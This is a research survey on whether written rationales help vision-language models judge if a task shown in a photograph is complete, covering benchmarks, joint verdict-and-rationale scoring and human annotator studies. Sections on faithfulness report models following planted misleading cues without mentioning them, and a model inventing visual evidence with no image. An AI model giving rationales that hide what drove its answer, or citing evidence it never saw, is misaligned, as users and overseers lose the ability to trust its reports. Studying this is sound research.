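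The researchers then tested two of the models with several thinking budgets. Average accuracy at counting colours rose from 49.0% with no thinking to 59.2% with 2,048 tokens, then levelled off. Average accuracy at counting all the blocks fell from 37.4% to 19.8% with 4,096 tokens. Colours are easy to list in writing, but the number of blocks depends on how two views of the object fit together, and one long reasoning text contains repeated attempts at that question, none of which settles it. In a hand-annotated sample of reasoning texts, 42 of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer contained a misreading of the image.

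However, thinking helped every model at every level of *VisRes Bench* (2025), a three-level test of visual reasoning. With thinking off, the models with public weights scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5 gained only a little from more thinking, which suggests a small amount was enough.

The type of task explains much of the disagreement. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with ordinary ones and found that the thinking models did better on tasks that need extended reasoning but not on pattern-matching tasks. Hidden thinking, like a written rationale, should therefore make little difference when a model judges whether "Fold the cloth" is done.

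### How well current models judge robots

None of those tests covers judging whether a task is complete. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) does, using 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, unlike the mismatched photographs in Ego4D-PMD. The best of the 13 models tested had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four.

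The models always had more than one image to judge from. For most sources they received video, or 32 frames from it if they couldn't process video, and some sources had up to three cameras. Two sources provided only still images from the start and end of each attempt. The one closest to the cloth task has two photographs per attempt, taken by one camera, showing a robot arm in a household scene. Half of its 100 attempts are failures, which its creators made by altering successful ones.

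| Model | Average balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with two photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o's average happens to match its 69.2% on Ego4D-PMD, but the images, the tasks and the handling of its answers all differ. With two photographs it did little better than guessing, even though the first showed the scene before the attempt, which Ego4D-PMD doesn't provide. A score based on 100 attempts is too imprecise to rank models with similar scores, but the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash is large.

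*FailBench* doesn't test whether thinking helps. Each model ran with its recommended settings where these were available, and most of the general-purpose ones were reasoning models. Navasardyan and colleagues tested the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B for another purpose, and it averaged 0.675, compared with 0.69 for the thinking version. That difference is small, and the two versions may have had different prompts.

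They also report that Gemma's reasoning was longer when its verdict was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464 when it was right. They take this as a sign that more reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The difference makes it unlikely that Gemma got the hard attempts wrong because it rushed them. But hard attempts may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so only a test with different thinking budgets could show what effect the extra reasoning has.

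Gemma's hidden reasoning contained some of the same errors that LLaVA made in its self-dialogs. In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stayed empty. Gemma's reasoning included a verification step, but it described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another case, Gemma gave the verdict "success" when grapes appeared from one camera to be in the robot's grip, although two other cameras showed them still on the table. Someone judging a single photograph from the misleading angle could easily make the same mistake.

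Changing the images helped more reliably. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash draw a rectangle around the part of the scene that would show whether the task had succeeded, then judge a crop of that area. Cropping corrected 223 errors and introduced 160 new ones, raising the model's average from 0.773 to 0.797. Even so, no model exceeded 0.60 on full-frame recordings of assembly work, where success can depend on whether two small parts are properly in contact.

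### Several facts in a single pass

When the first token is the verdict, any reasoning has to happen in one pass through the network. Each layer works on the results of earlier layers, and the number of layers is fixed, so every step of the reasoning has to fit within them. If the verdict depends on whether two edges of the cloth lie together, the network has to locate the edges in earlier layers and compare their positions in later ones. A model that writes a rationale can write down where the edges are and use that text as input to later passes.

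Models seem to combine several facts without writing out a rationale. In a study by Kancheti and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.7% when asked for direct answers. Its score fell to 38.6%, about the same as guessing, when a plain grey image replaced each picture, so the higher score depended on the images. A typical question is about where one object is in relation to another. To answer without writing anything first, the network has to locate both objects and compare their positions.

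Training can help a model do more without intermediate text. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, Qwen3.5-27B gave the right number of blocks for every colour on 3.0% of objects before training and 68.6% after training on 800 examples. The training changed only the language part of the model, so the improvement came from better use of the same visual information.

But the trained model often failed when it had to count colours and compare the counts internally. Asked which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time when it answered from the images and 74.2% when it received its own counts as text. For objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%, so it could almost always compare the counts once they were written out. Xu and colleagues found a similar limit on questions that combined several visual judgements.

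FlipSet gives weaker evidence of the same kind. Wang and colleagues tested 24 models on the separate skills that the task requires. The models recognised 90.4% of the time that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, but rotated the characters correctly only 26.1% of the time. They averaged 10.3% on the full task, but this is little evidence about how well they combine skills, because most of them could hardly rotate the characters even when tested on rotation alone. Qwen2.5-VL-72B provides better evidence because it always recognised the difference in viewpoint and got 50.5% of the rotations right. It would be reasonable to expect a score of about 50% on the full task, but it scored 33.9%.

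### What would count as an implicit reason

An implicit reason can be defined as a fact that the model infers from the image and that affects its verdict, but that it doesn't write down. For the cloth, one such fact might be that two of its edges lie together. People may also have unstated reasons, so comparing models with people requires a definition that doesn't depend on text.

One way to look for such a fact is to train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict it from the network's internal signals. If the probe can tell whether the edges meet in photographs it wasn't trained on, the signals contain that information, though the model may not use it. A probe recovered every colour count for 65.0% of objects from the image signals entering the language part of Qwen3.5-27B, when the model's own answers did so for 3.0%. The probe may have done some of the counting itself, since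 it was trained on 800 examples.

To show that the verdict depends on the fact, a researcher could alter the model's internal signal for that fact while leaving the photograph unchanged. If weakening the signal for "edges together" raises the probability of "not completed", the signal affects the verdict. Weakening it should also have little effect on unrelated answers, such as the colour of the cloth, because otherwise the change may have disrupted the whole network.

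It is easier to change the image, for example by photographing the same table with the cloth folded, with it unfolded, and then with a different tablecloth. The verdict should change with the fold but not with the tablecloth. *GridWM-Judge* applies this idea to simple simulated worlds, using matched versions of each episode that differ as little as possible. It finds that models' verdicts on success can change after harmless changes in the wording, the order of the evidence or the way the scene is drawn. A model whose verdict about the cloth changed that easily would not be relying only on the fold.

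Even a model that passed the photograph test might not have an implicit reason in the strict sense. It might go straight from a visual pattern to "Yes" without first working out a separate fact about the edges. This would be hard to distinguish from reasoning for "Fold the cloth", because the visible fact and the verdict are almost the same. The tomato seedling instruction would make a better test, since the positions of the soil, the seedling and the trowel are separate facts that a researcher could look for one at a time.

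A reason can also affect verdicts without making them more accurate. *See2Think* (2026) studied models that receive new images partway through a task. Correct images sometimes improved overall accuracy little or not at all, while wrong ones generally lowered it. The models relied on the images even when the images didn't help, and a verdict could depend on a fact inside the network in the same way.

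Accuracy alone can't show whether a model has implicit reasons. The idealised judge that only looks for the object could match the human score of 72% without any information about whether the cloth is folded. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, three models scored 51% on one task without images because they gave the same answer every time. On another task, turned into a multiple-choice test with the right answer always third, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images by always choosing the third option.

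Low accuracy doesn't rule out implicit reasoning either. A model may correctly work out that the edges of the cloth lie together and still answer "No" because it is biased towards that word.

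## Scoring the rationale as well as the verdict

A tester who asks for a rationale can score it along with the verdict. Suppose a model correctly answers that a cloth has not been folded, but the reason it gives is that the person isn't wearing gloves. The model gets the point if only the verdict is scored, but not under joint scoring, which requires both the verdict and the reason to be right. Researchers call both scores "accuracy", although the second is stricter.

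### Four outcomes and two scores

A rationale is sound if its statements are true and point to the correct verdict. Since the verdict can be right or wrong and the rationale sound or unsound, each item has four possible outcomes. This table gives invented results for one model on 100 photographs:

| | Sound rationale | Unsound rationale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 52 | 18 | 70 |
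| Wrong verdict | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The model's verdict-only score is 70%, and its joint score, which also requires a sound rationale, is 52%. The 18 items with a correct verdict but an unsound rationale include cases like the missing gloves. The six items with a sound rationale but a wrong verdict are stranger. In these, the model might correctly describe the edges of the cloth as lying together and still label the task unfinished.

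For the same set of responses, a joint score can't be higher than the verdict-only score. After a self-dialog, GPT-4o's joint score on Ego4D-PMD could therefore be at most 55.4%.

Storks and colleagues didn't calculate a joint score. Their plots of LLaVA's results use colour to separate outcomes much like these four, with the dialogs judged on relevance and informativeness, but they don't report how many verdicts fell into each group. They also had no reference rationales to mark against, partly because, they say, different sets of questions can be equally good. Any joint score needs a standard for what counts as a right reason, and the tests that report one use very different standards.

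### True-or-false checks with an explanation

*Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViVerBench, a set of 3,594 true-or-false checks on images. Its 16 kinds of task include matching a picture to a detailed description, counting, and checking mazes, charts and robot scenes. Half the items are true, and each false item comes with a reference explanation of what is wrong. Experts reviewed the items and explanations.

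A model must give a verdict and an explanation. For the joint score, GPT-4.1 compares the model's explanation with the reference explanation, but only when the correct verdict and the model's verdict are both "false". A correct "true" verdict earns the point regardless of the explanation.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.4% | 68.7% |
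| Seed 1.5-VL | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 57.8% |

Gemini drops from first place to third. It loses six points, all on the false items, so on roughly 12% of those it gave the right verdict with an explanation that didn't match the reference. The gap was much larger on some tasks. On mazes, GPT-5 got 50.7% of verdicts right, which is no better than guessing, and 31.7% when the explanation also had to match.

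Checking explanations only for "false" verdicts favors a model that always answers "true". Zhang and colleagues put the joint score for random guessing at 25%, since a guesser gets half of the true items right and has no valid explanation for the false ones. A model that always answered "true" would score 50% on both measures, because its explanations would never be checked. An assistant that approved every attempt to fold a cloth would have the same advantage in a test designed this way.

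Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on this kind of checking. Nine-tenths of the reward was for a correct verdict and the rest was for using the right format, with none for the explanation itself. The verdict-only score rose from 57.0% to 65.3%, but the joint score rose only from 52.3% to 55.9%. On the robot scenes, verdict accuracy rose from 67.1% to 72.8% while joint accuracy fell from 62.7% to 42.4%, a decline that verdict scores alone would not have shown.

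### Right answers with weak reasoning

*EgoCoT-Bench*, by Dai, Jiao and Lin, is the closest of these tests to the cloth task in subject matter. It has 3,172 multiple-choice questions about 351 first-person videos, some from Ego4D. One of its 12 subtasks is to identify which step a person is on or whether a step is complete. The best model got 81.1% of the questions in this subtask right, and people got 98.7%.

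For each question, a language model wrote a reference rationale from verified records of the objects, hands and times in the video, and people then checked it. Another language model, Qwen-Max, scores the tested model's reasoning against this reference from 0 to 5. Dai and colleagues call a right answer "spurious correct" if its reasoning scores 2 or less. The joint scores below are the accuracy multiplied by the share of right answers that are not spurious.

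| Model | Accuracy | Share of right answers that are spurious | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.3% | 7.3% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.7% | 9.1% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9% | 4.3% | 65.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 60.8% | 9.6% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 60.8% | 24.7% | 45.8% |

The two LLaVA models look equally good until the reasoning counts, and then the larger one falls nine points behind.

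For most models the gap is modest, but its size depends on the pass mark. The 19 models' average reasoning scores ranged from 1.85 to 3.08 out of 5, so much mediocre reasoning passes. Raising the pass mark by one point could greatly lower the joint scores for the same responses.

Dai and colleagues compared Qwen-Max's scores with human ratings of 2,800 responses. The two matched exactly 75.3% of the time and were within one point 96.7% of the time. This agreement is good, but a one-point difference can move an answer across the pass mark.

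### Looking in the right place

A rationale can be a location instead of text. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Low-Latency Vision-Language Models with Doubly-Correct Predictions in Egocentric Visual Understanding*, count a prediction as "doubly correct" if the model names the right action in a video and also locates the object the person is handling. They score the location in space and in time separately. For space, a heat map of the model's response to the image must cover the object. For time, the model must identify the frames that contain it. They compare the results with annotated outlines of the objects, so no language model does the grading.

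They tested ActionCLIP, a fairly small model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. On Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of skilled activities, its published percentages imply these outcomes per 100 clips:

| Evidence scored | Both right | Only the action right | Only the evidence right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the object is | 10.0 | 50.9 | 6.6 | 32.5 |
| When the object is in view | 59.8 | 1.1 | 36.6 | 2.5 |

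ActionCLIP's doubly correct score is therefore 10% if the evidence is spatial and 60% if it is temporal. The temporal test is easy, and the model passed it on 96% of clips. The spatial test is hard, but the model was no more accurate when it passed. It named the right action on 60% of the clips where the heat map covered the object, compared with about 61% of all clips. Either the model often recognises actions from something other than the object, or the heat map is a poor record of what it used. In both cases, a high doubly correct score would be weak evidence that the object led to the prediction.

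Wang, Du and colleagues also report the share of right predictions that have right evidence, which would be 52 out of 70, or 74%, in the invented example above. This share is misleading on its own. When they used one simple method to remove a fifth of the weights in the part of ActionCLIP that processes images, accuracy fell to 3.25%, but the share of right predictions with right spatial evidence rose from 16% to 86% because so few right predictions were left.

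Newer models can choose where to look by zooming in. In *From Illusion to Intention*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that one such model, DeepEyes, answered 89.1% of questions about small details correctly, but its zooming was only 57% accurate. When they trained a model with rewards for zooming in on the right region as well as for right answers, it scored 90.1% on the same test, so better evidence doesn't have to reduce the accuracy of the answers.

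### Did the stated reason produce the verdict?

Even a perfect joint score wouldn't measure faithfulness, the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the verdict. A model might judge a cloth folded because the room is tidy, then give the true but unfaithful reason that its edges lie together. LLaVA invented a bottle in its self-dialog, but that false reason would be faithful if it led to the verdict of "completed", as it may have. People's accounts of their own reasons can be unfaithful too.

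The text alone can't settle the matter, so researchers change something and observe the effect.

**Altering the rationale.** If a verdict depends on the statement that the cloth is lying flat, changing the statement should change the verdict. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 recoloured photographs. Each came with a visual mark and a text hint that both endorsed the same wrong answer. The researchers placed different texts before the model's answer:

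| Text placed before the answer | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's rationale from when it had the misleading cues | 3 |
| The model's rationale from when it had no cues | 30 |
| Only the answer it gave when it had no cues | 38 |
| The rationale from when it had no cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

A rationale can change a model's verdict just by stating one, which seems to explain most of the rise from 3 to 30. The bare answer did better than the whole rationale, and the model adopted that answer all 50 times, even when it was wrong. With the answer removed, the rationale barely helped. The edited rationales contained mostly general strategies, though, so specific visual details might still have helped.

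A self-dialog can have the same problem. Even when the questions can't include words such as "completed", a "Yes" to "Is the cloth folded?" nearly states the verdict. A verdict that stays the same after an edit is also hard to interpret, because the model still has the photograph and may have had two good reasons for its answer.

Researchers can test a rationale by planting a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a tick drawn beside one answer, then checking whether the model follows the cue and whether the rationale mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that models, even those specialised for reasoning, rarely mention subtle cues in an image compared with explicit ones in the text.

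A model may mention a misleading cue in its rationale and still give the answer the cue suggests. Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons in 50 scenes it had answered correctly without cues. With misleading marks on the images, it chose the wrong answer they indicated 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its rationale didn't mention the marks. When the researchers added a misleading text hint as well, it chose the wrong answer 49 times, but only six of its rationales mentioned neither cue. The model had improved greatly by the usual measure of openness, although its answers had got worse. Most of the mentions were also incomplete, since 35 of the 49 rationales mentioned only the text hint.

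Asking the model to be more open didn't reliably help. On 40 of the polygon scenes, requiring it to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues cut unmentioned errors from six to zero, but it still chose the endorsed wrong answer 39 times. On recoloured photographs, the same request raised the rate of unmentioned errors from 83% to 95%.

Current commercial models vary in whether they mention the misleading cues they follow. When both the image and the text contained misleading cues, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. These samples are small, and another language model judged what counted as a mention, though it agreed with human labels in 112 of 113 checks.

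If a model can write an equally convincing rationale without the photograph, the rationale is poor evidence that it used the photograph. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 questions about what images and videos imply but don't show. It scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. The prompt for the second run included an instruction not to guess and to admit when there wasn't enough information.

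GPT-6 Astra sometimes guessed anyway when it had no image, and gave reasons. Asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, it correctly answered no and explained that the director was too far away. Asked about the origin of a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, it attributed the channel to a flash flood or mudflow and described exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs as the visible evidence. This response passed even though the model had no image.

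Guo and colleagues chose these examples from the responses that passed, so they don't show how often the model invents evidence. The model passed only four questions on all three attempts, which suggests luck more than knowledge. But its successes were concentrated on questions with two possible answers, and a task-completion judgement also has two. On a balanced test such as Ego4D-PMD, a model with no photograph could get half the verdicts right and support each with a plausible remark about the cloth.

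The automatic judge in this test, Claude Opus 5, received a reference answer but not the image. A judge that can't see the image can detect an invented detail only if it contradicts the reference.

### Do rationales help the person using the model?

Storks and colleagues argue that models need to be transparent because they are unreliable. A user who can follow a model's reasoning can decide whether to act on its verdict. They also argue that opaque verdicts make the models harder to improve.

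For users, the benefit of a rationale has to make up for any loss of accuracy. Suppose a user reads GPT-4o's self-dialogs and reverses the verdicts that seem wrong. If they never reverse a right verdict, they have to reverse 31% of the wrong ones to match GPT-4o's 69.2% accuracy without a rationale. If they reverse one right verdict in ten, they have to reverse 43% of the wrong ones. LLaVA lost less accuracy, so its user would need to reverse only about 14% of its wrong verdicts, again assuming they never reverse a right one.

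Storks and colleagues didn't test whether users can do this, and other experiments give reason to doubt that they can. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. Greater reliance is of little use when a model is right 55% of the time, though it helps when a model is nearly always right and people trust it too little.

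In that experiment, users relied less on incorrect answers when sources were provided or when the explanation was inconsistent with itself. The effect of inconsistency partly supports Storks and colleagues. A cook who read that the mustard was on the countertop and also on the floor would have good reason to ignore LLaVA's verdict. But a wrong rationale that is consistent gives no such warning, and training a model to write more coherent rationales could remove a signal that users rely on.

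*Believing without Seeing* (2025) cites some studies of question answering that suggest explanations help people detect errors, but many others that found plausible explanations lead people to accept wrong predictions. In its own experiments with vision-language models, people relied less on wrong predictions when they also received scores for the quality of the explanations. An explanation may therefore be safer when it comes with an independent check.

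Unlike most people in these experiments, the cook can see the cloth on the table and easily check a claim that it is lying flat. But someone who can check that easily may not need the assistant's verdict. A rationale should be most useful when the user can see the scene but doesn't know what a finished step looks like, for instance when repairing an unfamiliar machine. It may be riskier for someone supervising a robot from another room, who has to trust the description.

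A designer could avoid the loss of accuracy by having the model give its verdict first and explain it afterwards. But the explanation would then have played no part in the decision, and most users wouldn't know that.

Developers can benefit from rationales without exposing users to any of these risks. The self-dialogs helped Storks and colleagues find errors that a "No" alone would not have revealed, such as invented bottles and overlooked trowels. A developer could run self-dialogs on stored photographs to look for such errors and still give users the more accurate direct verdict. However, the errors in the dialogs might not be the ones that affect the direct verdicts.

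## How people judge the same photographs

Twelve people judged 100 of the test photographs for Storks and colleagues, and the majority verdict was right on 72.0% of them. They answered yes or no without giving written reasons, as a model does in the verdict-only test. Storks and colleagues assume that people form a rationale anyway. Some research on perception supports this assumption, but it could mean several things.

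### Three judgements on each photograph

Storks and colleagues drew the 100 photographs at random from the test set. Each annotator judged 25 of them, and every photograph received three judgements. Each annotator was either a co-author of the study (but not the first author) or a peer of the authors. All were proficient in English, had or were working towards an undergraduate degree, and were unpaid.

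For each photograph, participants read the instruction and answered whether the person had successfully completed the task. The "No" option was worded "They did something wrong". Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Annotators were right 71.3% of the time on average. Their mean confidence was 3.52, about halfway between "moderately confident" and "very confident". The average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people, was 0.572, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

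Taking a majority vote helped surprisingly little. If three judges are each right 71.3% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.713³ + 3 × 0.713² × 0.287 = 0.80.

Voting should then have added almost nine points, but it added less than one, so the annotators must often have made the same errors on the same photographs.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If the annotators said "yes" about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.572 means that two annotators agreed on about 79% of the photographs. Combined with the two accuracy figures, this gives approximately the following split:

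| Annotators whose verdict matched the label | Photographs out of 100 (estimate) |
|---|---|
| All three | 55 |
| Two | 17 |
| One | 15 |
| None | 13 |

By this estimate, the annotators agreed with each other more often than they agreed with the label. All three got 13 photographs "wrong", probably because some photographs are misleading and some labels are doubtful. Guessing can't account for that many. Three people who guess at random are all wrong one time in eight, so they would have to guess on about 100 photographs to produce 13 such cases. Storks and colleagues treat the human score partly as a measure of data quality, and conclude that the task is "fairly subjective and difficult for humans".

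A similar pattern appears in video. In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, Loginova and Keller (2026) had five annotators judge whether the labelled mistakes in a sample of 25 videos from each of four datasets would affect the outcome or were acceptable variations. The annotators could compare each mistake with a correct performance. They counted only 51% of the labelled mistakes as real in EgoPER, the recipe videos that Ozsoy and colleagues also used, and between 65% and 74% in the other three datasets. Yet they agreed with each other very closely on EgoPER (0.912 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), so people can agree on what counts as a mistake and still reject many of a dataset's labels.

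### What the annotators knew that the models didn't

Storks and colleagues also gave the annotators written instructions to look for the objects they would expect the task to involve, and to judge from the objects' appearance and location whether the task was done. In the worked example, "slice an apple", the answer is "No" if the photograph shows only whole apples and "Yes" if it shows a sliced apple. When the objects were missing or partly out of view, or the photograph was blurry, the task might still have succeeded, and the annotators were to make their best guess.

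This advice settles two questions that the models' verdict-only prompt leaves open. A photograph of a sliced apple doesn't show who sliced it or when, so a strict judge could refuse to call the task complete. The example shows that the visible result is enough. A strict judge might also answer "No" whenever the apple is out of view, and the guidelines warn against doing so automatically. The models received no such advice, and tuning the mistake threshold τ can't supply it.

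The guidelines also describe a simple way to form a rationale: think of the objects, find them, check their state, then decide. Many of the questions that Storks and colleagues wrote as examples for the self-dialog follow the same order. For "Peel the onion", for example, they wrote questions about whether there is an onion and whether its skin is off. So the annotators had instructions for finding reasons, even though they didn't have to state them. They may not have followed these steps on every photograph.

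### Three readings of an "implicit" rationale

Storks and colleagues note that GPT-4o's 69.2% without a rationale is close to the human score. They add that the comparison is uneven because GPT-4o produced no rationale, while people, they assume in a footnote, form one "implicitly". Their human study can't confirm this assumption because it recorded verdicts and confidence but no reasons or response times.

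The assumption might mean that annotators reason silently in something like sentences, such as "There is a cloth, its edges lie together, so it is folded." This would be the human counterpart of a model's hidden thinking.

It might instead mean that an annotator sees that the edges lie together and reaches a verdict from that, without putting anything into words. This would be closer to a model that computes its verdict in a single pass. A verdict-only test then wouldn't leave out any step that people take.

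On the weakest reading, annotators could give a reason if asked. But they might make it up only then, in which case it would have played no part in their verdict.

### What people take in at a glance

People can recognise an action in a photograph very quickly. Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025), in *Actions at a glance*, showed 30 people 70 photographs of actions for between 33 and 500 milliseconds each. A scrambled pattern followed each photograph to stop people from processing an afterimage. The participants then described what they had seen, and ten other people rated the descriptions. Participants needed to see a photograph for about 60 milliseconds to recognise an action in general terms, such as "working", and for about 100 milliseconds to recognise a more specific action, such as doing pottery.

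People can tell who is doing what to whom from even shorter exposures. As *Thematic roles* describes, Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell showed people scenes for 37 or 73 milliseconds, such as a girl pushing a boy. At 37 milliseconds, people still did better than chance on questions such as whether the boy was performing the action.

People did less well in an experiment cited by Reger and colleagues, which used line drawings of complex scenes. They correctly identified the action in only 19% of trials after 100 milliseconds and 46% after 300. *Seeing for speaking* reports better results for an easier question. People who saw drawings for 100 milliseconds could tell 80% of the time whether the figures were interacting sensibly, and with photographs 30 milliseconds was enough for this kind of decision.

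These findings apply only partly to egocentric images. The photographs used by Reger and colleagues each had a person at the centre, whose posture is a strong clue to the action. In images from a head-mounted camera, the hands are usually the only visible part of the wearer. Recognising that someone is folding something is also different from judging whether they have finished.

*Identifying shape transformations from photographs of real objects* is closer to the cloth example. Participants looked at photographs of objects made of different materials, which someone had twisted, crumpled, bent or folded, and had to identify what had been done to each one. They did far better than chance, so people can infer a past action from the shape it leaves, at least for materials that deform smoothly. The experiment included nothing that breaks or splinters, and it didn't test whether people could tell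 if a change was complete.

Actions also differ in whether they have a visible end. Ji and Papafragou, in *Is there an end in sight?*, start from the linguistic distinction between bounded events, which have a built-in endpoint, and unbounded ones, which don't. *Dwell Times Reveal Effects of Abstract Event Type on Attention Allocation* gives filling a glass with milk as an example of the first and shaking a bottle of milk as an example of the second. The level in the glass shows how far the filling has got, but the shaking ends when the person decides to stop, which a photograph can't show. "Fold the cloth" is more like filling the glass, though a cloth folded once may or may not need another fold.

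Viewers may also fill in what they haven't seen. *How does it end?* found that people more often falsely remembered seeing missing parts of an event when they had seen how it ended. Its participants watched edited videos, but something similar could happen with a photograph. An annotator who sees a neatly folded cloth may assume that someone folded it. That assumption would usually be right on Ego4D-PMD, since the label for a success depends on an action that the photograph doesn't show.

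These experiments show that people need only a very brief look to get the information for a judgement. None of them shows that people judge without reasoning, because they limited viewing time but not thinking time. Participants in the study by Reger and colleagues had unlimited time to write their descriptions, and could have worked out "doing pottery" afterwards from a remembered jar and a pair of hands.

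### When judging takes longer

Checking a specific claim against an image is much slower. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), ten people read image descriptions written by three versions of a vision-language model. Every description contained an error, but the participants had to judge whether it matched the image. They took 11.8 to 13.2 seconds on average, depending on the version, and caught 60% to 77% of the errors. Some of that time went on reading, but reading alone is unlikely to explain why they took over a hundred times longer than the exposures above.

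Claims about the same image could differ greatly in how hard they were to check, depending on the detail. For their dataset, Pang and colleagues had five people check each item, with a limit of 20 seconds. Almost everyone noticed when a description called a cloudy sky clear, but people struggled with a claim that a boat was wooden, because its material was hard to make out.

Ego4D-PMD probably contains both kinds of judgement. For "Fold the cloth", an annotator may see at once that the picture shows a notepad and no cloth. Deciding whether a screw is tight, or whether the soil around a seedling is the soil the instruction means, may take several seconds of looking back and forth. If so, annotators may reason silently in words about some photographs and not others, and a single assumption about how humans judge them would be too simple. Response times for each kind of photograph would have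 helped to show this.

### Requiring annotators to give reasons

Asking people to justify their verdicts can make those verdicts considerably more accurate. The best-known evidence comes from research on web search. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In the standard version, workers gave only a rating. In the rationale version, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. For each version, the researchers collected five judgements per page on 700 pages and compared them with existing expert judgements.

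| | Rating alone | Rating and supporting quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The accuracy figures treat each page as either relevant or not relevant. The researchers ignored the quotations when they calculated these scores, so the improvement came from the requirement alone.

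McDonnell and colleagues suggest that the difference in time is small because both versions require the same mental process, which the quotation only makes explicit. This is very close to the assumption about implicit rationales. But if the process were the same, accuracy should have been the same too, and it rose by 15 points. Requiring a quotation must have changed either how people judged or who did the judging.

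Both are plausible. A worker who has to find a supporting passage can't just click an answer and move on. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a longer account of the experiment, that equal pay for both versions may have led some workers to avoid, abandon or rush the version that seemed slower. If careless workers avoided it, average accuracy would rise without anyone judging differently. The times in the table come only from workers who completed at least 20 tasks. They were about 8% of all workers but supplied around half of the judgements.

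When the researchers kept only judgements whose quotations overlapped with another worker's, the combined accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. Workers who were right tended to quote the same evidence. In another version, four reviewers saw the first worker's rating and quotation and could change the rating, and the combined accuracy was again 96%. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) later used the rationale design to collect about 25,000 judgements on 5,000 document-topic pairs.

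The twelve annotators of Ego4D-PMD would probably gain less from such a requirement. They were colleagues with an interest in the study, not anonymous workers paid five cents a page, so they were less likely to be careless. Evidence is also harder to miss in a photograph than in a long web page read hastily. Still, the annotators may have made some errors by overlooking a small object, and having to point to the evidence could have helped them avoid those.

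Giving a rationale may also slow trusted annotators down more. Kutlu and colleagues describe earlier work by Zaidan and others, in which an author and two students marked the phrases that showed whether a film review was positive. Marking them doubled the time per review. Zaidan and others didn't test whether the marking made the verdicts more accurate.

### When explaining makes people worse

Having to give reasons can also lower the quality of a judgement. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Trained tasters had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th for the American product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports*. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others answered unrelated questions. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had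 an average correlation of 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter, and then adjust their opinion to fit. LLaVA may have done something similar when it generated a question about protective gear and then judged that a screw was not tight. However, agreement with experts is only a rough standard for the students' judgments, because there is no correct answer about which jam a student ought to like, whereas whether a cloth is folded is a matter of fact.

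Describing something in words can also interfere with remembering it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Of those who later spent five minutes describing the robber's face, 38% then picked him out of eight photographs, compared with 64% of those who did an unrelated task instead.

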